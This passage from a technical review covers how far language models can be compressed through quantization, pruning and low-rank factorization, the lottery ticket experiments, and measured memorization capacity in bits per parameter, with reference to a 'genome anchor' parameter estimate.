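Kumar and colleagues wanted the lowest loss for a fixed amount of training computation. Rounding only the weights saves no training computation on ordinary hardware, because both inputs to a multiplication need the same format. They therefore rounded the weights, the activations and the numbers used in attention, all to the same precision. Each kind of rounding does its own damage, so the multiplier for the model is roughly the cube of the one for weights alone:

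N_eff = N × (1 − e^(−P/γ))³

If the compute needed to process a token is proportional to N × P, the best precision is the one that gives the most effective parameters per unit of compute. When only the weights are rounded, that means using as few bits as possible. With three kinds of rounding, the factor that reduces the effective parameter count is cubed, so very low precision loses too many effective parameters and the best value is P ≈ 1.9γ. With two kinds, the factor is squared and the best value is about 1.26γ. Maskey and colleagues found γ = 3.71 for evenly spaced values. Using this value for every kind of rounding brings the formula close to all three estimates.

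| What gets rounded | Best precision by the formula | Estimate from experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | As low as possible | 1 to 2 bits |
| Weights and activations | 4.7 bits | About 4 bits |
| Weights, activations and attention | 7.1 bits | 7 to 8 bits |

The close match is partly luck. Activations needn't have the same γ as weights, and at 4 bits the squared formula gives a multiplier of 0.44. QuEST achieved 0.70, so better rounding methods clearly help. Still, a gap between 8 bits and 1 bit can arise without any disagreement about how much a weight can hold.

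The best precision also depends on how much memory goes to things other than rounded weights. A model with more parameters needs larger embeddings, which stay at 16 bits and use up some of the memory saved by rounding the other weights. Maskey and colleagues found that the best precision at 8 gigabytes was 1 bit with k-means but 2 bits with evenly spaced values. For very small memory budgets, it can be higher still.

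Studies disagree more substantively about whether the best precision changes as training budgets grow. Kumar and colleagues predict that it stays the same if developers can freely choose the model size and the amount of data. *Mixed Precision Scaling Laws for Quantized Pretraining* (2026) predicts that it rises. Its formula includes a lasting error from rounding during training, which presumably matters more once the rest of the loss is small. *Scaling Laws for Floating-Point Quantization Training* (2025) also finds that it rises, but estimates that 4 to 8 bits gives the best performance for the compute used over a wide range of budgets. In its tests on 366 trained models, Kumar and colleagues' formula fitted poorly for low-bit floating-point numbers.

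Dremov and colleagues found the opposite trend when they held the model's memory fixed, with the best precision falling as training computation grew. The two findings are compatible because using fewer bits per weight fits more parameters into the same memory, which increases the computation needed for each token. Such a model can therefore be trained on very little text unless a lot of computation is available.

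Models in working products have used more bits per weight than the lowest estimates suggest they need. *Variable Bit-width Quantization* (2026) reports that Apple's on-device model mixes 2-bit and 4-bit weights, and that it needs an average of 3.7 bits per weight to match the uncompressed version and 3.5 to avoid a significant loss of quality. In the paper's own experiment, a small model learned the precision of each group of weights during training. It ended up with 4 bits for the first block, 2 bits for the others and an average of 1.18 bits for the output layer, where the precision depended on how common each token was.

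### Parameter count as a measure of capacity

If 12 billion parameters at 4 bits and 31 billion at 1 bit produce models of similar ability, parameter count alone can't measure what a network can learn. Total bits can't either, since the 4-billion-parameter model takes up the same memory and does much worse. The genome anchor of 7.5 × 10⁸ parameters is therefore incomplete unless it also gives the number of bits per parameter. Under Maskey and colleagues' fit, that many parameters count as about 740 million effective parameters at 16 bits each and 235 million at 1.25 bits.

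Kumar and colleagues calculate that a developer with a fixed amount of computation who lowers precision should use more parameters and less data. Each low-bit parameter should therefore get fewer training tokens than a 16-bit one, but the genome anchor's formula sets the amount of data by parameter count, regardless of precision.

All of this assumes that extra parameters can make up for lost bits, but *pQuant* (2026) reports that adding parameters was not enough to extract more information from 1-bit models. It attributes this to the limited range of functions that 1-bit matrices can express under a common scaling rule. Its models were far smaller than the 31-billion-parameter model and used a different rounding method, so the two results may not conflict.

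Researchers disagree more deeply about the form of the loss formula. Formulas that use an effective parameter count imply that a large enough low-bit model can match any full-precision model. Dremov and colleagues instead add a rounding penalty to the ordinary loss. Part of that penalty depends only on the number of bits, so extra data or parameters can't remove it. Under their formula, a 1-bit model could never reach the loss of a sufficiently good 16-bit model. Both kinds of formula fit well over the sizes tested so far. *Scaling Laws for Precision in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (2026) notes that both are empirical fits and that there is no general theory for choosing between them.

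The multiplier may also vary with model size and length of training. *Scaling Law for Quantization-Aware Training* analyses 268 training runs and finds that the error from 4-bit rounding falls as models grow but rises as they train on more tokens. If so, a 4-bit parameter could be worth 0.7 of an ordinary one in a briefly trained model and less in a heavily trained one. QuEST's multipliers come mostly from models trained on 100 tokens per parameter, while Llama-3-8B was trained on nearly 2,000.

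### The full-precision copy

Training a 1-bit weight takes much more than 1 bit of memory. Bonin (2026), in *Error Diffusion Replaces Latent Weights*, counts 97 bits per weight in the standard method: a 32-bit copy, two 32-bit running averages of past gradients, and the weight itself. A model with 100 million 1-bit weights takes up about 1.2 gigabytes during training and 12.5 megabytes when finished. Such a network arguably learned with 32-bit weights and merely ended up with 1-bit ones.

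Most of those 97 bits are unnecessary, at least in small models. Bonin replaced the copy and both averages with a single small counter for each weight, which stores the part of past updates that hasn't yet changed the weight. When the counter passes a threshold, the weight flips and the counter keeps the remainder. Updates are usually too small for the counter to record exactly, so the method rounds them up or down at random, with probabilities that make the result correct on average.

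With an 8-bit counter (9 bits per weight in total), the loss stayed within 3 percent of the standard method's in models with up to 19 million parameters in their 1-bit layers. With a 4-bit counter, the loss was up to 18 percent higher than with the 8-bit one, and the gap grew with model size on both text collections Bonin used. *Beyond Shadow Weights* (2026) tests another alternative to the full-precision copy on a much larger model, Llama-3.2-3B. At 2 bits, this method performed better than ordinary quantization-aware training and reduced peak memory by 26 percent.

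The network needs this extra memory only while it is learning, so the memory counts towards what learning requires but not towards the number of bits needed to store what the network has learned. In Bonin's experiments, a weight that ends up with 1 bit seems to need about 5 to 9 bits during training, and nobody has shown whether that range holds for models with billions of parameters.

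## Removing weights: pruning and low-rank factorization

Engineers can also shrink a network by storing fewer numbers. Pruning sets weights to zero, and low-rank factorization replaces a large matrix with the product of two thin ones. Researchers have pruned 90 percent or more of a language model's weights, but the file doesn't shrink in proportion, because it must also store the positions of the remaining weights.

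### How to choose which weights to remove

The simplest rule removes the smallest weights. Size is a crude guide, though, because the loss can be very sensitive to a small weight. In *Optimal Brain Damage* (1989), LeCun, Denker and Solla instead estimated how much the loss would rise if a weight disappeared. Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, give the derivation. If weight i changes by Δ, the loss changes by about

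gᵢΔ + ½HᵢᵢΔ²

where gᵢ is the gradient and Hᵢᵢ is the curvature, which tells how fast the gradient changes as the weight moves. In a fully trained network the gradient is close to zero, so the first term drops out. Removing the weight means Δ = −wᵢ, which gives

estimated damage = ½Hᵢᵢwᵢ²

A weight of 0.5 with a curvature of 0.1 scores 0.0125, and a weight of 0.1 with a curvature of 10 scores 0.05, so pruning should remove the larger weight first. The formula leaves out interactions between weights. If two weights do the same job, each may look dispensable even though removing both would be harmful.

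Calculating curvatures for billions of weights takes a lot of compute. Jang and colleagues approximate them with a running average of squared gradients, which Adam, the usual training algorithm, already keeps.

Wanda and SparseGPT, two popular one-shot methods, use a small amount of calibration text and need no retraining. Wanda ranks weights for removal by multiplying each weight's absolute value by the overall size of its input. This is Optimal Brain Damage's idea applied to a single layer, because removing one weight adds wᵢ² times the average squared input to the layer-output error. SparseGPT also uses the correlations between inputs and adjusts the surviving weights to offset each removal, much as GPTQ does when rounding.

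*Prune Gradually, Adapt Sparsely* (Randrianantenaina, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) removed 70 percent of Llama-2-7B's weights. The model's perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 5.47 to about 50,000 with the size rule, but only to 77 with Wanda and 28 with SparseGPT.

### Single weights, fixed patterns and whole parts

All three methods can remove weights anywhere in a matrix, which does the least damage but leaves an irregular pattern that ordinary processors can't use to run faster. A common compromise is the 2:4 pattern, which keeps two weights in every group of four and runs faster on Nvidia's processors. In *Compression Scaling Laws*, Frantar, Evci and colleagues (2025) trained a 100-million-parameter model with half its weights at zero. Its loss was 3.223 when the zeros could be anywhere and 3.274 with the 2:4 pattern. Keeping 64 weights in every 128 also gave 3.223, so the increase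 comes from the small size of the groups.

Pruning can lower performance much more in a finished model. *LLMs can Compress LLMs* (2026) reports that removing about 43 percent of the weights of Qwen3-8B lowered its MMLU score from 77.4 to 56.7. Removing four of every eight weights in a fixed pattern lowered it to about 36.

Structured pruning removes whole attention heads, hidden units or layers. This leaves an ordinary smaller network that doesn't need to record the positions of its remaining weights, but it removes useful weights along with useless ones. In *WUSPruner* (2026), Qwen3-8B averaged 59.5 on six tests with 15 percent removed, 54.7 with 20 percent and 43.1 with 30 percent. Larger models seem to lose less performance. *Deterministic Differentiable Structured Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) reports that removing 20 percent lowered the average score of Qwen3-32B from 72.1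 to 71.1 and that of Qwen3-4B from 65.4 to 63.0. With 50 percent removed, Qwen3-32B still scored 66.5.

### Accuracy at each sparsity

Some language models can lose half their weights in one shot and still reason well, if the calibration text suits the task. *Reasoning Models Can be Accurately Pruned Via Chain-of-Thought Reconstruction* (2025) pruned Qwen3-8B to 50 percent sparsity. The pruned model solved 94 percent of MATH-500 when the calibration text included worked reasoning, and 89 percent when it contained only the problems. Qwen3-1.7B solved 79 and 57 percent, respectively. On the harder AIME25, the smaller model's score fell from 33 percent to 27 with reasoning text and to zero with ordinary web text, though AIME25 is short enough that its scores are noisy.

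Higher sparsity requires retraining. Jang and colleagues removed weights in 50 small steps and trained the remaining weights throughout, on 524 million tokens of general text. The table shows their results for Qwen3-8B-Base. The question-answering score is an average over seven tests, and random guessing would score about 36.

| Sparsity | Perplexity | Question answering | GSM8K (mathematics) | NQ-Open (factual recall) |
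|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6.93 | 65.1 | 87.6 | 25.9 |
| 70% | 9.00 | 57.8 | 28.1 | 14.4 |
| 90% | 13.49 | 44.8 | 2.4 | 5.6 |
| 95% | 16.08 | 41.6 | 2.9 | 3.6 |
| 99% | 23.39 | 39.0 | 2.1 | 1.0 |

Perplexity understates the damage here. At 70 percent sparsity it has risen by less than a third, but the model has lost two thirds of its mathematics score. At 90 percent the model can hardly do any school mathematics and has lost about two thirds of its question-answering advantage over guessing. Jang and colleagues didn't retrain on mathematics, so some of the mathematical ability might be recoverable.

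Removing weights gradually helps because the remaining weights can be adjusted before the next cut. When pruned gradually to 90 percent sparsity, Llama-2-7B reached a perplexity of 11.60, compared with 14.11 when Jang and colleagues made a single cut with the same scoring rule and then retrained. Even limited training can help. Randrianantenaina and colleagues trained only a small set of weights at a time, on about 67 million tokens. Gradual pruning to 90 percent gave a perplexity of 463 with no training and 20.7 when 0.3 percent of the weights were trained at a time.

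### Counting the mask

The record of which positions hold surviving weights is called a mask. If a fraction s of the weights is zero and the zeros follow no pattern, the mask costs the binary entropy of s per position:

H(s) = −s log₂ s − (1 − s) log₂(1 − s)

With b bits for each survivor, the total is

bits per original weight = H(s) + (1 − s) × b

| Sparsity | Mask | 4-bit survivors | Total | Mask bits per survivor |
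|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 | 2.00 | 3.00 | 2.0 |
| 70% | 0.88 | 1.20 | 2.08 | 2.9 |
| 90% | 0.47 | 0.40 | 0.87 | 4.7 |
| 95% | 0.29 | 0.20 | 0.49 | 5.7 |
| 99% | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.12 | 8.1 |

At 90 percent sparsity, with the remaining weights stored at 4 bits, it takes more bits to record a weight's position than its value. The model has a tenth of its original weights, but its file is more than a fifth the size of an unpruned 4-bit file. The mask, which records the positions, takes fewer bits if the weights are pruned in a fixed pattern. The 2:4 pattern keeps two weights in each group of four, which allows six arrangements, so its mask takes log₂ 6 / 4 = 0.65 bits per weight instead of the 1 bit needed when any half of the weights can be kept. The mask also takes slightly fewer bits if some layers are sparser than others.

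Assuming 4 bits per surviving weight is realistic. When Jang and colleagues rounded the surviving weights of Qwen3-8B-Base to 4 bits with round-to-nearest, perplexity rose by only 0.41 at 70 percent sparsity and 0.18 at 90 percent.

Formats built for speed take more space than the formula implies. Jang and colleagues ran Llama-2-7B at 95 percent sparsity in 2.19 gigabytes of memory, compared with 13.6 for the original. If the remaining weights are stored at 16 bits each, an ideal code would need about 0.9 gigabytes for the pruned matrices, plus 0.5 for the embeddings and output layer if those are not pruned. The rest comes from recording the weights' positions less compactly and from working memory.

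### Pruning and quantization at equal bits

For Llama-2-7B, we can compare pruning with WaterSIC, the rounding method based on waterfilling. The pruning result at 50 percent sparsity comes from Randrianantenaina and colleagues, and the other two come from Jang and colleagues. The bit counts assume that the weights left after pruning are stored at 4 bits each, but the pruning perplexities were measured with those weights unrounded, so they are slightly too low.

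| Sparsity | Bits per original weight | Perplexity when pruned | Perplexity with WaterSIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.00 | 6.66 | 5.65 (3 bits) |
| 70% | 2.08 | 7.52 | 6.57 (2 bits) |
| 90% | 0.87 | 11.60 | 22.43 (1 bit) |

Quantization is clearly better at 2 and 3 bits, even though the pruned models were retrained. Below 1 bit, pruning does better, probably because of the retraining. If the weights are Gaussian, removing the smallest 90 percent discards 56 percent of the total variance, whereas an ideal code using the same 0.87 bits per weight would leave an error of only 30 percent. At 50 percent sparsity, the figures are 7 percent for pruning and 1.6 percent for an ideal 3-bit code. For weights like these, pruning uses bits inefficiently until training repairs the damage. With the much smaller training budget of Randrianantenaina and colleagues, perplexity at 90 percent sparsity was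 20.98, close to WaterSIC's 22.43.

Direct comparisons mostly favor quantization over pruning, at least at moderate compression. *Pruning vs Quantization* (Kuzmin, Nagel and colleagues, 2023) tested both methods on nine models and found that quantization usually did better, except perhaps at very high compression. *Half the Experts, All the Code* (2026) compared them at equal memory on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Rounding weights to 3 bits had almost no effect on programming test scores. For smaller files, removing whole experts and keeping the others at 4 to 5 bits beat rounding everything to 2 bits on one test and tied with it on another.

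Sparsity also takes more bits per effective parameter than quantization when it is imposed from the start of training. Frantar and colleagues found an effective-parameter multiplier of 0.871 at 50 percent sparsity and 0.622 at 75 percent, compared with 0.702 for 2-bit weights. Including the mask, a 75 percent sparse network with its remaining weights at 16 bits takes 7.7 bits per effective parameter, while a 2-bit network takes 2.8. If storing the remaining weights at 4 bits did no further harm, the sparse figure would drop to 2.9. That study did not test this combination, and *Unified Scaling Laws for Compressed Representations* (2025) describes its sparsity experiments as limited.

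### Low-rank factorization

Any matrix W with m rows and n columns is a sum of patterns, each the product of one column of numbers and one row of numbers. The singular value decomposition (SVD) finds these patterns and ranks them by strength, called the singular value. Keeping only the strongest r patterns gives a rank-r approximation, and no other matrix of that rank has a smaller squared error. That error is the sum of the squares of the discarded singular values.

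A rank-r approximation of an m × n matrix stores r columns of m numbers and r rows of n numbers, or r(m + n) in total. A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix has 16.8 million entries. At rank 2,048, the factors also hold 16.8 million numbers, so the approximation saves space only when the rank is below half the matrix's width. At rank 1,024, the factors hold half as many numbers as the original matrix.

Factorization is therefore worthwhile only if the singular values fall off quickly. In a large square matrix of random Gaussian numbers, they fall off slowly. The strongest half of the patterns hold about 89 percent of the total squared size, and the strongest quarter hold 62 percent. A factorization with half as many numbers as the original matrix keeps only the strongest quarter, so it would leave an error of 38 percent. With 4-bit factors, it would use 2 bits per original weight. An ideal rounding code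 that also uses 2 bits per weight leaves an error of 6.25 percent.

Factorization can compete only if trained matrices are much more concentrated than this. They do have some strong directions, as Han and colleagues found in a DeepSeek lookup table, but about four fifths of that table's variation lay outside the top 16 directions, and dropping most of it would be a large loss.

As with rounding, it is better to minimize the error in the layer's output than the error in its weights. Suppose a layer multiplies one input by 3 and another by 2, and the inputs have typical sizes of 1 and 4. Plain SVD at rank 1 keeps the 3 and discards the 2, which leaves an average squared output error of 2² × 4² = 64. Keeping the 2 and discarding the 3 leaves an error of only 3² × 1² = 9.

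Activation-aware methods make this correction. *Predicting LLM Compression Degradation from Spectral Statistics* (Xu, 2026) describes two. ASVD multiplies each column of W by a number that grows with the size of its input, applies SVD, and then reverses the scaling. SVD-LLM adjusts the factors by least squares to bring the layer's outputs on calibration text as close as possible to those of the original layer. One version of SVD-LLM first transforms the inputs to make them uncorrelated.

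Xu tried to predict the damage from the singular values alone, using Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters and Gemma 3 models with 270 million to 27 billion. The main predictor is stable rank, the sum of all squared singular values divided by the largest squared value. It is 1 if a single pattern makes up the whole matrix and equals the full rank if all patterns are equally strong. At rank k, the relative squared error must be at least

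1 − k / stable rank

A random 4,096 × 4,096 matrix has a stable rank of about 1,024, so a rank-512 approximation must lose at least half of the sum of squared weights. At rank 1,024, this lower bound falls to zero, but the true loss is still 38 percent. The bound is therefore weak in the range that matters most.

The best formula multiplied the average stable rank by γ, the share of parameters kept. For models compressed with ASVD, its predicted accuracy losses had a correlation of 0.890 with the actual losses when only attention layers were compressed, and 0.839 for feed-forward layers. Each prediction came from a fit that excluded the case being predicted. Xu suggests that feed-forward layers are less predictable because they multiply two sets of activations together, so the damage depends on where the errors fall.

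These correlations probably overstate how well the method would work on a new model, because Xu tried dozens of formulas and reports the best for each combination of method and layer type. With all layer types pooled, the best correlation was 0.773 for ASVD and 0.280 for plain SVD, and no formula's correlation with pooled perplexity exceeded 0.093. Xu's explanation of the product is also doubtful, because it treats γ as the severity of compression, but a larger share kept means milder compression. Singular values seem to indicate something about how compressible a layer is, but they don't yet give a reliable number of bits.

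### The lottery ticket experiments

Frankle and Carbin (2018), in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, note that pruning could remove more than 90 percent of the weights in earlier image-recognition networks without harming accuracy. If so few weights are enough, training the small network from the start should save a lot of computation, but earlier attempts had given worse results than pruning a large network. Frankle and Carbin suspected that the small networks' starting weights were the cause, and tested this with a simple procedure.

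1. Give a network random weights and save a copy of them.
2. Train the network.
3. Remove the smallest weights, typically 20 percent of those left.
4. Reset the survivors to their saved starting values and repeat from step 2.

"The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis" calls a pruned network a winning ticket if it trains to at least the original network's accuracy in no more steps. The paper reports finding winning tickets in all the networks tested.

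| Network | Task | Original weights | Smallest share that still matched the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenet | Handwritten digits | 266,000 | 3.6% |
| Conv-2, Conv-4, Conv-6 | Small photographs | 1.7 to 4.3 million | Just over 2% |
| VGG-19 | Small photographs | 20 million | 1.5% |
| Resnet-18 | Small photographs | 271,000 | 11.8% |

The original starting values were essential at these sizes. When Frankle and Carbin kept Lenet's mask but drew new random starting weights, accuracy began to fall with 21 percent of the weights left, compared with 2.9 percent for the winning tickets. The weights in winning tickets moved further during training than the other weights did, so their starting values weren't already close to the trained ones.

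The mask also contains information, because it comes from a network already trained on the data, so the winning ticket starts with the benefit of several complete training runs. A mask that keeps 3.6 percent of Lenet's weights in no particular pattern takes up to 59,000 bits, or about 6 bits per surviving weight.

The procedure was already fragile on the deeper networks. It found winning tickets in VGG-19 and ResNet-18 only when the learning rate rose gradually at the start of training, and for ResNet-18 the peak learning rate also had to be lower than usual. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, the procedure failed. *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2019) reports that a pruned ResNet-50 reset to its starting values reached 73.7 percent accuracy, 2.4 points below the full network. Randomly chosen weights did almost as well, at 73.1 percent.

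The remedy is rewinding, which resets the remaining weights to the values they had shortly after training began. In *Stabilizing the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2019), rewinding to 4.4 percent of the way through training produced a ResNet-50 with 70 percent fewer weights and no loss of accuracy. The full-sized network still has to go through the first part of training, and finding which weights to keep requires training it to the end.

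Other researchers disputed how much the starting values matter. *Rethinking the Value of Network Pruning* (2018) found that networks produced by structured pruning trained just as well from new random weights, and that Frankle and Carbin's starting values gave no advantage at the best learning rate. Frankle and Carbin confirmed that VGG-19 could lose up to 80 percent of its weights and still train from new random values. The original values made a difference only when more weights were removed.

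In two larger studies, networks pruned during training outperformed the same sparse networks trained from the beginning, whether those started from new random values or the original ones. The studies were *The State of Sparsity in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) and *The Difficulty of Training Sparse Neural Networks* (2019), the second of which tested ResNet-50 on ImageNet. *Towards Understanding Iterative Magnitude Pruning* (Maene, Li and Moens, 2021) gives a likely explanation for the tickets that do work. It found that winning tickets retrain to the same regions of weight space as the network they came from, and concludes that finding them requires training the full network first.

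Some evidence points the other way. *Sparse Networks from Scratch* (2019) matched the accuracy of full networks with networks that stayed sparse throughout a single training run. On small photographs, VGG16 needed 5 to 10 percent of its weights and AlexNet 35 to 50 percent. For language models, *The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis* (2026) found that a large enough random subset of weights sufficed for fine-tuning with reinforcement learning. But that model had already been trained normally at full size, so the result concerns only how many weights fine-tuning needs.

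### Compressible size and trainable size

A network that can be compressed to a certain size after training may not be trainable at that size. In a small example, Jang and colleagues pruned the language model Qwen2.5-1.5B until it had about as many weights as Qwen2.5-0.5B. The pruned model had a perplexity of 12.03, compared with 12.87 for Qwen2.5-0.5B. For two OPT models, the perplexities were 25.23 for the pruned model and 27.60 for the one trained small. Part of this advantage comes from a larger file, because the masks that record which weights remain add 17 and 30 percent to the bits when those weights are stored at 16 bits each.

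Pruning doesn't always beat training a smaller model. Llama-2-70B at 90 percent sparsity has about 7 billion weights left, and Randrianantenaina and colleagues measured its perplexity at 11.69. The unpruned Llama-2-7B has a perplexity of 5.47. They retrained the pruned model only briefly, which may explain much of the gap, but the result shows that a large model's remaining weights aren't automatically worth more than a small model's weights.

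Sparse training often uses a full-sized set of weights that the finished file leaves out, just as 1-bit training uses full-precision copies. Frantar and colleagues got their multiplier of 0.622 at 75 percent sparsity by choosing the largest weights again before every step, which required keeping all the weights in memory. Each surviving weight was worth about 2.5 ordinary parameters, but only because training could choose from four times as many weights as it kept.

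This matters for the genome anchor because its formula uses P, the parameter count, to calculate how much data training needs, so P has to describe a network that training can find. If a trained network still works after losing 90 percent of its weights, that doesn't show that someone could have trained a network a tenth as large, or that P should be ten times lower. The number of bits in the compressed network only puts an upper limit on the storage the trained network needs.

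## How many bits of data a parameter can memorize

Compressed files put upper limits on how much information a network needs. Memorization experiments give lower limits, because a network that can reproduce random data must hold at least as many bits as the data contain. Researchers have used these experiments to measure storage capacity, the most bits of training data a network can memorize. The two best-known estimates are about 3.6 and 2 bits per parameter.

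A network's storage capacity is the most it could memorize, which differs from its file size and from how much it has learned. An untrained network with 8 billion BF16 weights takes up 128 billion bits and has memorized nothing, but by these estimates it could memorize 16 to 29 billion bits.

File size is a hard ceiling on capacity, and *MLPs are Hebbians* (2026) gives the proof. W weights of b bits each have at most 2^(bW) settings. If a network has to answer K questions with V possible answers each, there are V^K possible sets of answers, and each set needs its own setting of the weights. Therefore

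bW ≥ K log₂ V

A fact with 1,024 possible answers takes 10 bits to store, so a thousand such facts take 10,000 bits. A network needs at least 625 weights of 16 bits each to hold them.

### Random sequences

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues measured capacity in *How much can language models memorize?*, posted in 2025 and presented at ICML in July 2026. They trained GPT-style models on sequences of random tokens, which contain nothing to generalize from, so a model can predict them only by memorizing them.

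Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, repeated the measurement on a small scale and explain how it works. Each of their sequences has 64 tokens drawn from a list of 2,048, so a token carries 11 bits and a sequence carries 704. A trained model's probabilities also give a code length for the sequence, by the same −log₂ p rule as for ordinary text. The difference is what the model has memorized:

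memorized bits = 704 − code length (or zero, if this is negative)

If the trained model needs only 100 bits to encode a 704-bit sequence, it has memorized the other 604. The total memorized across the training set grows with the number of sequences at first, then levels off. Tan, Du and Feng saw this with a LoRA adapter, a small set of new weights trained on top of a frozen model. Their adapter had 197,000 weights and stored 620,000 bits from a training set of 1.4 million bits, the same amount from 2.9 million, and 653,000 from 5.8 million.

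Morris and colleagues trained hundreds of models with 500,000 to 1.5 billion parameters and found that the total amount a model memorizes levels off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. The average was 3.51 bits with 16-bit training and 3.83 with 32-bit training, so doubling the number of bits in each weight added only about a third of a bit of capacity per parameter.

The plateau rises with longer training. When Tan, Du and Feng trained all the weights of a model with 2.2 million parameters, they measured 3.04 bits per parameter after 16,000 steps, 3.62 after 64,000 and 3.95 after 256,000. By the end, doubling the number of steps added only 2 to 4 percent, so the true limit is probably not far above 4 bits.

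Capacity also depends on where in the network the weights are. Adapters of about 37,000 weights stored 3.06 bits per weight when placed in the feed-forward layers and 2.03 when placed in the attention layers.

A model can also predict a sentence of real text well because it knows the language. Morris and colleagues therefore separate information about the process that produces the data (generalization) from information about the particular dataset (unintended memorization). As they enlarged the training set, models memorized until their capacity was full. Then unintended memorization fell and the models began to generalize. This makes sense if storing a pattern shared by thousands of sentences reduces the loss more per bit than storing the details of any one sentence.

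### Synthetic facts

Allen-Zhu and Li (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured how many facts a model can store. They invented people, gave each a random birth date, birth city, university, major and employer, and wrote biographies from randomly chosen sentence templates. Apart from the name, each person carries about 47.6 bits. Only the names and the facts count towards the total, because stock phrases such as "received mentorship and guidance" carry no knowledge about the person. The number of bits per parameter is

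R = [N log₂(N₀ / e^p₁) + N log₂(S₀ / e^p₂)] / P

N is the number of people, N₀ the number of possible names (160 million), S₀ the number of possible combinations of facts, and P the number of parameters. p₁ and p₂ are the model's average losses per person, in nats, on the name and the facts. With 10 million people, each name adds log₂ 16 = 4 bits, which brings the total to 51.6 bits per person, or 516 million bits in all. A model with 258 million parameters that learned all of this perfectly would store 2.0 bits per parameter.

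Allen-Zhu and Li trained models with 1 million to 500 million parameters, showing them each fact 1,000 times, usually in different words. The best models at each size stored at least 2 bits per parameter, and none stored more than 2.3. The shape of the network hardly mattered, and even models without any feed-forward layers came close to 2. With only 100 exposures per fact, the maximum fell to about 1 bit per parameter.

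To check that the models could use these facts, they fine-tuned each model on questions about half of the people and tested it on the other half. The models could use most of what they had memorized to answer correctly. Only models right at the limit lost accuracy, by a factor of about 1.2. These results depended on the varied wording of the biographies. When every person had just one fixed biography, the models still stored slightly less than 2 bits per parameter, but earlier work by Allen-Zhu and Li had found that models trained on such data could answer almost no questions about it.

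Rounding the trained models to 8 bits barely reduced their capacity, so facts can make up about a quarter of an 8-bit file. Rounding to 4 bits reduced the capacity to 0.7 bits per parameter. This is a much larger loss than most benchmarks show at 4 bits, perhaps because Allen-Zhu and Li had filled their models to the limit and left no spare capacity to absorb the rounding errors. They also got the 0.7 figure with only one method, GPTQ, applied after training, and they suggest that good 4-bit models may need to be quantized during training.

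### Why the estimates differ

Two studies help explain the gap between 3.6 and 2 bits per parameter. In *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) searched for the narrowest one-layer model that could learn every triple in a set of random triples of the form "Paris, capital of, France". In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, Song and Ye (2026) applied the method of Morris and colleagues to small models that had to learn one random label for each short input.

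| Study | What the model memorizes | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | Random sequences | About 3.6 |
| Tan, Du and Feng | Random sequences | 3.95 |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Facts in biographies, 1,000 exposures | About 2 |
| Basareh and colleagues | Random triples, all correct | 2.04 to 2.19 |
| Song and Ye | Random labels | 0.785 |

Training length explains why models store less information about rare facts than frequent ones, but it probably doesn't explain most of the gap. Tan, Du and Feng trained a 197,000-weight adapter on 4,096 sequences. After 16,000 steps, it had processed each sequence about 2,000 times, only twice as often as Allen-Zhu and Li showed their facts, and it already stored 2.9 bits per weight. Basareh and colleagues allowed up to 40,000 exposures and still measured little more than 2 bits per weight.

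Measured capacity depends heavily on the standard of success. Tan, Du and Feng trained an adapter with 550,000 weights on a Qwen model. It stored 98 percent of the content of 800 sequences, 93 percent of 1,600 and 54 percent of 3,200, or 1.0, 1.9 and 2.2 bits per weight. The adapter thus stored the most in total when it failed to store nearly half of the data. Morris and colleagues use the highest total as their measure of capacity, whereas Basareh and colleagues accept only a model that gets every triple right.

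This can't explain Allen-Zhu and Li's result, because their estimator also counts partial knowledge. But their models had a harder task than reciting a random sequence, which always appears in the same order. A model trained on biographies has to produce the right university after the right name in many different sentences, and the formula counts no bits for the weights that do this. That seems to me the most likely reason for the gap, but none of these studies trained the same network on both kinds of data.

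The number of bits per parameter also depends on which parameters are counted. Allen-Zhu and Li leave out the embeddings of tokens that never occur in the biographies, so they count 88 million parameters in GPT-2 small instead of the usual 124 million. With the usual count, 2 bits per parameter would become 1.4.

Song and Ye's low figure probably reflects their training settings, which were fixed, while Basareh and colleagues tuned theirs extensively. In one test, Basareh and colleagues used similar data, with 96 subjects, 96 relations and one random answer for each pair. Their smallest successful model had a width of 45, which works out to about 1.8 bits per parameter. A measured capacity is only what a particular training procedure reached, and no single constant holds for every network.

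### Whether capacity grows in proportion to size

Basareh and colleagues dispute that capacity grows in proportion to parameter count. They found that the number of triples a model could memorize grew exponentially with its width, the length of the vector that stands for each token. They argue that earlier researchers missed this by training too briefly and tuning too few settings.

The finding applies only to parameters outside the embeddings. The largest dataset had 49,920 triples about 16,640 entities, or about 700,000 bits. A model of width 19 learned all of it with 4,617 parameters outside the embeddings. That would be 152 bits per parameter, more than a 16-bit or 32-bit number can hold, so most of the information must be in the embeddings. The embeddings had about 316,000 parameters, because every entity had its own vector. Counting all parameters gives 2.2 bits per parameter, and this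 ratio levelled off as the datasets grew. Counted this way, the experiment supports Allen-Zhu and Li more than it contradicts them.

Basareh and colleagues also cite a proof that roughly √N parameters are enough to memorize N facts. For a million yes-or-no facts, that would be about a thousand parameters, each holding a thousand bits. A weight of fixed precision can hold only a fixed number of bits, so capacity can't keep growing faster than the number of parameters.

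### Mixture-of-experts models

A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters for each token, but it can store data in all of them. Allen-Zhu and Li tested models with 32 experts per layer that used 8.8 percent of their parameters at a time. After 1,000 exposures to each fact, these models stored about 1.5 bits per total parameter, 1.3 times less than ordinary models. After 100 exposures, they stored 1.5 times less. Dividing the 1,000-exposure capacity by the active parameters would give about 17 bits each, more than a 16-bit number can hold.

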